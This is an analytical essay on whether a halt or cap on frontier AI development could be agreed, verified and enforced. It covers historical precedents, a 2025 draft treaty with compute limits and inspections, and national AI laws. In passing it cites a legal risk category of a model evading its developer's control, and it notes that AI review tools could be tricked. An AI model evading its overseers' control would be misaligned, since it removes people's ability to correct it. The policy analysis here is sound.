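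Leo Szilárd asked other physicists not to publish sensitive results on fission, and they withheld many of them until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several powers then started weapons programmes. One scientist's disagreement was enough to end most of the effort, which is very close to what Yudkowsky feared from AI researchers. MIRI still thought that Szilárd had probably slowed the German project, though Germany fell so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered.

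Keeping research secret can also alert other countries to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

Grace also studied the Asilomar conference. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to suspend a large group of experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. According to an account carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, this self-imposed moratorium on basic research was unprecedented, and it worked. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and graded the experiments by risk. They kept the most dangerous off limits and let the others resume with precautions.

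The biologists at Asilomar gave up little. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the new methods had no practical application yet, so nobody was giving up sales. MIRI's *New report* (2015) adds that the dangers turned out to be effectively nonexistent and that the conference plausibly averted regulation. If so, Asilomar is an awkward precedent for people who want governments to restrain AI, because the scientists' restraint may have kept the government out. Such precedents are also rare. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015) identifies only two clear cases of scientists calling for a moratorium until they had met to sort out the issues, along with several that might qualify.

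Human cloning is a better case for the optimists. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody is known to have cloned a person. A Council of Europe agreement prohibits it in some European countries, but the UN's 2005 declaration against cloning is not binding, and most countries that forbid it do so through their own laws. Heritable gene editing has followed a similar course. *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2015) describes how a group of biologists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium in April 2015. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A third gene-edited child was born later, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years.

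Grace stresses that countries held back from techniques such as embryo editing without explicitly coordinating, although these techniques could have made them more competitive. I think the incentive was weaker than that suggests, because a country that edited its embryos would wait twenty years for any advantage, and a rival could notice and copy it in the meantime.

### Grace's list of slowed technologies

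In 2022, Grace listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that people had drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. Besides cloning and gene editing, the list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), geoengineering and recreational drugs. It also includes a vaccine against strep A. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

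She also argued that economic incentives to develop a technology are weaker than people assume, even when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial infections were killing around 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

The list shows that people don't build every profitable technology as fast as they can, but it is much weaker evidence that the whole world can hold back at once. France built nuclear power stations while other countries were giving them up, American companies fracked while France banned it, and farmers in the Americas planted the modified crops that Europe refused. Partial restraint was good enough for these technologies because a country that abstained could avoid most of the local risk. Only a few technologies on the list, chiefly cloning and germline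 editing, have been restrained almost everywhere.

### Why arms control is rare

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money by doing so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the obstacle is inspection, because access that would reassure one side may also show it where and how to attack the other. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

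They put this into a model. One state can arm in secret while another watches. Arming costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the watcher still notices the attempt with probability τ. Let G be the value to the first state of being armed, compared with being caught and punished, and let S be what the two sides save between them by avoiding an arms race or war. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal can hold if

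[λ + τ(1−λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the most that the cheat can expect to lose when the deal ends, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watcher has to notice at least 22% of failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, it has to notice at least 63%. A weapon that states can build quickly therefore needs much closer inspection. If inspections thorough enough to catch more than half of a state's attempts would leave that state dangerously exposed, a deal is possible for the slower weapon but not for the faster one.

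In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether the other side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would reveal cheating at once, and the inspecting side could then respond just as it would have without a deal.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries:

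- **Between the world wars:** The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".
- **The Cold War:** An attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, and a similar deal succeeded in 1972, once satellites could do the counting. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" of intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for narrower checks, including a sensor at a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.
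- **Iraq before 2003:** Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded his life, and the CIA had placed agents among the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn it, so their aims conflict too deeply for meaningful limits. This argument is hard to reconcile with START, though it may fit the years since. Cameron (2020) thinks, in *What History Can Teach*, that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If Cameron is right, Washington and Beijing might be more attracted to an AI agreement that also kept everyone else behind them.

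Vaynman later worked with another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, on technologies that have both military and civilian uses. They asked how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. If the uses look alike, a treaty needs close inspection, which reveals many secrets if the technology is also widely used. They examined 24 weapons technologies and found a "dead zone" where both problems occur. Drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology all fall in it. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement that states reached on a technology while it was in this zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the zone too, and consider the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable.

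That forecast concerns military AI, where an inspector would have to work out what a system is for. A cap on all training above a certain size would apply whatever the purpose, so inspectors wouldn't need to determine it. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1930s, when states could have banned all motor vehicles, both military and civilian. Spies could then have checked compliance without inspectors, but people would have had to give up cars and lorries. An AI halt that is easy to check would likewise restrict civilian AI.

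Technologies can also move into or out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for satellites and nuclear missiles. By 1970 the missiles were in silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart.

### AI beside the precedents

The successful treaties and bans shared some helpful features, though none depended on all of them. The next table shows which cases had each feature and includes frontier AI as of late 2026.

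| Case | Visible facilities | Scarce inputs | Low civilian value | Few holders | Danger only in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asilomar | No | Partly | Yes, in 1975 | Yes | No |
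| Cloning and germline editing | No | No | Fairly low so far | No | No |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the pessimists are right |

An optimist can point out that AI looks easier to control than chemical weapons, because the biggest data centres are visible from space, one company designs most of the chips, and only a few developers are near the frontier. The nuclear and chemical treaties show that a technology can be restricted even if it has valuable civilian uses, since they leave power stations and pesticide factories running. A cap on new models could likewise leave today's models in use. Asilomar and cloning show that people sometimes refrain from research that is dangerous in itself, even without inspectors.

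An optimist could also cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These chemicals were widely used in refrigerators and spray cans, and the world has stopped making almost all of them. When factories in eastern China secretly kept producing one, scientists detected it in the air and the Chinese government shut production down.

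A pessimist can answer that AI is the only item in the table that is both very valuable and dangerous to develop. The nuclear and chemical treaties forbid weapons but allow profitable uses, while a limit on AGI would forbid the product that companies most want to sell. The ozone treaty worked partly because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. The "yes" entries for AI may not last either, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

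Pessimists can also argue that every agreement in the table survived some cheating. The Soviet anthrax programme, North Korea's bombs and He's edited babies were all bad, but the world could carry on and respond afterwards. A START violation would have had to be enormous to matter, since each side kept thousands of warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas there is no obvious level at which more AI stops being useful. Anyone who cheated on an AI agreement would therefore have more to gain, and the others might have no chance to respond.

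I think the record favors the pessimists on a permanent halt and the optimists on a delay. No case in the table shows that states can prevent every violation forever. But several show that states can slow a technology for a decade or more when it requires large facilities and few actors have it, and both conditions still hold for frontier AI. How closely inspectors could watch AI facilities is a separate question.

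### Choosing the cases fairly

Both sides chose their cases already knowing the outcomes. Grace's list contains technologies that people slowed, so it could not include failed attempts. MIRI picked Szilárd and Asilomar because people already cited them as successes. Someone who starts from the Baruch Plan and the Soviet anthrax programme has instead chosen known failures.

Some cases are missing from discussions of precedents because almost everybody has forgotten them. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. Zaidi and Dafoe think the closest parallel to the Baruch Plan may be the attempts to put aviation under international control between 1920 and 1945, but advocates of an AI treaty hardly ever mention them. Technologies that inventors quietly abandoned are even harder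 to find because nobody recorded the decision.

Whether a treaty or ban counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. In 1985 the Biological Weapons Convention might have passed for a success, because the defector who exposed the Soviet weapons program had not yet come forward. START looked more successful in 2001 than it does now that its successor has lapsed. Restrictions on human cloning might likewise look less successful in 2040 than they do today.

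Researchers could build a fair sample by searching newspapers, parliamentary debates and scientific journals for every technology that officials or leading experts seriously proposed to restrain, and only then looking up what happened to each. They would decide in advance how to measure success, for example by comparing the number of countries that had the technology 10 and 25 years later with the number forecast. One group could then score each case for features such as visible facilities while another scored the outcomes, so that knowing the outcome did not bias the scoring of features. AI Impacts has begun this work by collecting early efforts to address predicted dangers and assessing how well each fits that category before assessing whether it succeeded.

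Vaynman and Volpe's survey is more comprehensive than most. They tried to cover every weapons technology of the modern era and reviewed the arms control agreements made from 1816 to 2010. But they left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI may have more in common with these than with weapons. States have never agreed to limit such supporting technologies, though they have also had little reason to try.

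Even a perfect sample would contain few cases much like AI. Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone has five technologies and one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Laplace's rule for small samples adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases. It gives a chance of two in seven, or 29%, if the convention counts as a success, and one in seven, or 14%, if it does not. Both chances are poor, but neither rules out an agreement, and the difference between them depends entirely on how one treaty is scored.

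There are so few cases that the details of each may be more useful than a count of successes and failures. Ord (2022) compares the history of the atomic bomb to another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land, which can warn of dangers but cannot serve as a map. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to pay more attention to how the people involved formed their beliefs and made their decisions than to the plan's failure.

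## Whether a limit on AI development could be verified and enforced

Even if the United States and China both wanted to stop, each would need to know that the other had stopped, and together they would have to restrain everyone else. The pessimists thought this was close to impossible. Yudkowsky thought a lasting limit would require governments willing to start nuclear wars and, according to his list on MIRI's website, a worldwide halt to hardware and software progress. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of his September 2021 chat, he saw "no obvious winnable position".

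### What anyone had worked out before 2023

Yudkowsky gave his reasons later that month in comments on a document by Richard Ngo, published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Ngo had ranked major past efforts by how much competent power they took, from the ban on chemical weapons up to the world wars. Yudkowsky put an AI ban near the top. He thought governments would have to close chip factories and existing clusters in many countries that profited from them, and that this would take credible military threats against former allies. He compared it to banning advanced metal-forging so that nobody could overtake the United States and China in making aeroplanes.

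Carl Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than the chemical one, but pointed out that people forge metal all over the world, while the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain. This partly persuaded Yudkowsky, who still worried that other countries would copy the chain. Shulman guessed that if the world lost ASML, which makes the chip-printing machines, it would replace the company within ten years but not within two. Yudkowsky found this reasonable. On that estimate, control of the supply chain might last for years, though it wouldn't affect the chips people already had.

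Neither of them described what inspectors would count or where they would look. Other early work was just as general. Shulman (2011) argued that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find an AI treaty harder to verify and enforce. The think tank CNAS (2022) expected limits on military AI to be difficult, though possible in some cases. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists studies on how to find AI chips and check what they are doing, the earliest of which are from 2023. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on training runs, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary, but his proposal was only a few sentences long.

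### The draft treaty of 2025

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, which now favours a halt, published a full design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its fifteen draft articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and each of the two would have a veto on its governing council.

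Coalition members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of a large run in 2026. DeepSeek used three times the limit to train its V3 model, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show inspectors the code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The coalition could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

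To enforce the cap, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a registered, monitored building, but could still use them to run existing models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level. They assume low-precision arithmetic, which makes the chips more than twice as fast as in the earlier estimate for a small team. The table gives their figures for larger clusters and the dates by which they hope each size will be registered.

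| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by | Useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with people who build data centres |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, sting operations |
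| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners who come forward |

The draft's main text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. A small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, which makes the delay less important.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine whether the owners are training a new model or running an old one. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow cables between them would prevent training but still let people use existing models. Inspectors would also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. By one estimate,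 secure monitoring devices inside the chips will take another two to five years to develop, so at first the coalition would need people on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material in a similar way, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to a registered building. It could cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave.

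Like Yudkowsky, the authors think that software progress has to stop too. Members would forbid research that made general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training it across scattered sites, and work on better AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so governments could plausibly keep track of the essential ones.

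### Force against outsiders

Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. They could then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The attacking country would have to state publicly its targets and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

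The same measures would apply to members that cheated and to countries that left. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The authors concede that such barriers are hard to build, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

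The design still relies on the pessimists' premise that governments must be willing to use force. That threat is credible against a small country that imports its chips, but much less so against the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

The council's rules make the treaty even harder to enforce against the United States and China. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every council member, and at first these two countries are the only members. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own soil or a finding that it had cheated. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse such an inspection, though nobody has yet demanded one. The proposal relies instead on both countries running their own intelligence operations and seeing everything the coalition's inspectors learn. If China blocked an inspection, American officials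 would probably assume it was cheating and prepare to resume development. The fear of restarting the race might deter both sides from cheating, but only if each could detect the other's violations in time.

### A gradual start

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and describe one possible path to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and other essential systems, and some tracking of chips. Later they would open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate the caps and test the inspections before bringing the treaty into force. The coalition would spend the following years on alignment and on problems such as mass unemployment,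 before anyone cautiously built a superintelligence.

Companies could keep racing during the first two stages, which only require governments to talk and share information. The paper estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. If the first two stages go slowly, they could use up much of that time.

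### Research that needs hardly any chips

The research ban is harder to check than the cap on training. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. About half of the methods took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Under the draft treaty, a researcher could own 16 H100s without registering them, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

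He sorts 28 ways of checking a research ban into four groups. The table gives his top-ranked method in each group and one he finds weak.

| What the methods are for | Number | Ranked first | A weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable |
| Watching known AI organisations | 12 | AI that reviews their code | Signed statements by employees, which would not stop a competent cheat |
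| Checking registered chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Chips that run only approved models, since similar controls on copying digital media have a poor record |
| Keeping dangerous AI and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Not developing AI that can do AI research | Relying on companies to keep secrets, which well-equipped states could probably steal |

Scher says that five of the 28 methods do not count as verification in the usual sense. Some of the others need years of development, but governments could start using whistleblowers and ordinary spying immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families.

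Inspectors can get around the problem of small experiments by reviewing training runs. A cheat might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but would usually need a large cluster to benefit much from it. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters and check the code for unfamiliar methods, the cheat cannot use the discovery on those clusters. Review fails if the cheat has a secret site big enough for training, or if the method works so well that a small site is enough.

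Governments could police research done on paper only through ordinary legal deterrents, interviews and informers. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative. A large fall seems likely, because most researchers want legal jobs and most investors want legal profits. A secret government project would be much less affected, since its staff would be following orders.

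AI that can do AI research would weaken all these checks. A secret project would no longer need experts, who might talk or be interviewed by inspectors. It would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. When Scher and his colleagues wrote the treaty, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A little over a year later, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Scher suggests preventing developers from building AI that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data, but the leading companies are already building it.

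### Secret sites and scattered chips

Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. According to the treaty proposal, intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s or more. Whether they could find sites with 1,000 is uncertain, and sites with fewer than 100 are expected to be quite hard to find. The proposal also estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records would not lead inspectors to every chip.

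A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the cap in 12 days, but at the same speed it would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations, the size of a large one in 2026. A cluster of 10,000 could finish that run in four months, though the agencies would have a good chance of finding a cluster that large. With today's methods, then, the sites that inspectors are likely to miss are mostly too small to match the leading companies quickly.

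Someone could also spread the training over many small sites. Eight groups of sixteen H100s, costing about $4 million in all, could reach 10^24 operations in three months if splitting them up didn't slow the training. The treaty's definition of a cluster includes chips in different places that work together over a network, and its research ban covers methods for training this way. These rules would make scattered training illegal, but to detect it, members would rely on informers and on "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales. According to the proposal, the coalition might have to lower the limit from sixteen chips to eight.

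### What inspectors would learn

Inspections of data centres would also reveal secrets, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem is why arms control is rare. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) finds some trade-off between monitoring and secrecy in every agreement with inspections. Inspectors would see training code and data that companies guard closely, and some of the clusters would belong to armies and intelligence agencies.

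The treaty partly addresses this problem. Inspectors would not be allowed to remove data or storage devices, and automated tools could read the code and report only violations. Scher warns that inspectors would have to be sure the right review took place every time, and that nobody had tricked the AI doing it. Military sites could have lighter checks, with less access for foreigners. That might make the treaty acceptable to generals, but a government that wanted to cheat could then hide its project at a military site.

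In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a weapon that a state can build quickly needs especially close inspection. The treaty would keep AI chips so that people could go on using today's AI, which makes the agreement easier to accept but harder to enforce. Its drafters admit that a country with chips already in place might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If members instead destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild.

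Some critics think inspections cannot work with China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while the United States and its allies would mostly obey their own laws. This is a strong objection to a treaty that relies on each country to police itself, but a weaker one to a treaty that puts American inspectors in Chinese data centres, though the inspectors would still have to find any secret ones.

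Countries would also have to want a limit enough to accept inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) judged that states would probably accept lower verification costs for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a low priority, but that this might change as the danger became more pressing. An article in War on the Rocks notes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

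### Keeping up with better methods

Better methods would also weaken the limit on unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold a year. At that rate, fewer than two chips could do in two years what sixteen can do now, and inspectors would soon have to worry about home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

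They address this with the research ban and a power to lower the limits quickly. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. How well this works depends mostly on how much research continues in secret. If research effort fell to a tenth of its former level, the top of Scher's range, and progress slowed in proportion, even a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 20% a year. The coalition would then have to halve its chip limit only about every four years, instead of cutting it to a sixth every year as it would without the ban.

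A single discovery could still undermine the treaty. The authors cite an estimate that the transformer alone saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress, and they admit that the treaty might fail if someone developed a new kind of AI that needed few chips.

### How the treaty would end

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, such as an expert consensus that alignment methods work, but leave the details open. Finke looked for guidance in eight sets of past agreements, from the Washington naval limits to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specified conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose.

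A good test for when to end a limit on AI development is hard to find. A treaty might end after a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause one, and a lack of accidents with weak systems shows little about stronger ones. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. Finke therefore proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for ending the limit. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end.

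Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. The clause is meant to protect members if an outsider begins to catch up, and Finke would drop it if no outsider could build frontier AI.

These terms would make the treaty easier to sign but less useful to anyone who shares MIRI's view of alignment. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race.

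In 2021, Yudkowsky saw no winnable position. His institute has since published a plan that it believes would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it soon. The plan would probably catch very large training runs, but it would be much less effective against small secret projects, especially once AI can do the research. The institute wrote in 2025 that the political will for the plan did not exist, and no group of states has since agreed to its caps.

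## What national frontier-AI laws restrain

Countries have not agreed on a cap, but the European Union, South Korea, China and three American states have adopted rules on advanced AI models for the developers they control. Yudkowsky's main forecast in September 2021, that governments would not react to AGI at all until people died, was therefore wrong. The American laws also cover the danger he had in mind. The New York State Senate's text of that state's law includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the catastrophic risks that a company has to manage.

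But a law can regulate developers without slowing them down, so the forecast that governments would not restrain AGI needs a separate test.

### The main laws

| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and others that the EU's AI Office designates | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
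| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
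| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety rules | Models trained with at least 10^26 operations that meet some further tests | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send the results to the government | 30 million won, about $20,000 | January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |
| China's measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and register before launch, control what the service generates | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | August 2023 |

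The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one and covers far more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, used public estimates from May 2026 to count about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26.

The EU act states its duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories must use outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one they already consider safe or they cannot find suitable experts. They also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That is close to a duty to stop development, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments.

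In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, but it did not propose changing the dates for these models. New York's original law would have applied from 19 March 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424 (Scope)* (2026), but on 27 March Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that starts on 1 January 2027.

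New York opened registration in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). No large company may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The rule covers training as well as sales, but a company can comply by filing its addresses, owners and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), so a company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share.

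China's measures are the oldest in the table and in one way the strictest, because a company needs clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public. The authorities had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Their tests focus on chatbots' answers, especially about politics. The measures exempt anyone who develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not limit training.

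### When a company's own promise becomes law

California and New York let each company write its own safety plan and fine it for breaking the plan. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, point out that both states' laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. This coverage matters to the pessimists because they expect the greatest danger to come before a company sells anything.

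A promise to stop can therefore have legal force. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, partly because of its own safety framework, California's law already required large developers to follow such frameworks. There is no sign that the law prompted the slowdown, but a large developer that ignored its own framework would now risk a fine as well as embarrassment.

However, a company can change its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards in February 2026, the month after California's law took effect, and the law did not forbid the change.

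The state fines are also small. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of sales. The largest EU fine for the same company would be $600 million, which would be hard to treat as a routine cost.

### What legislators took out

Stronger versions of both state laws existed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and set fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power, rising to 30% for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and a year later signed SB 53, which has none of these provisions.

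New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from deploying in the state any model that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably saw California's approach as less likely to provoke the industry.

Legislators in both states also considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which starts in 2027. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. The New York law's preamble supports this, since it describes the major developers as having already begun publishing safety plans voluntarily.

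### What Washington has done

The federal government has mostly tried to weaken the state laws. Two attempts to bar states from regulating AI failed in Congress in 2025. That December President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to consider withholding federal money from states with "onerous" ones. A leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not. A draft House bill from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years. California is still applying its law, and New York is still preparing to apply its own.

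The administration became more worried after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. The White House briefly considered requiring a review of the most capable models before release. The order Trump signed made the review voluntary and gave the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

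Days later, on 12 June, the government used its existing export-control powers to bar people who were not American citizens from two of Anthropic's newest models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed the company's response to concerns about one of the models. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

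A government that opposed AI regulation restricted a leading company's best models for eighteen days without needing a new law. This is evidence against the view that governments are too slow to act. But the restrictions only limited who could use finished models, and Anthropic could still train new ones.

It is unclear how much control the White House has kept. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models, but an official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

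In September six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

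### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have begun to propose much stronger measures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI kill switch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either. House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

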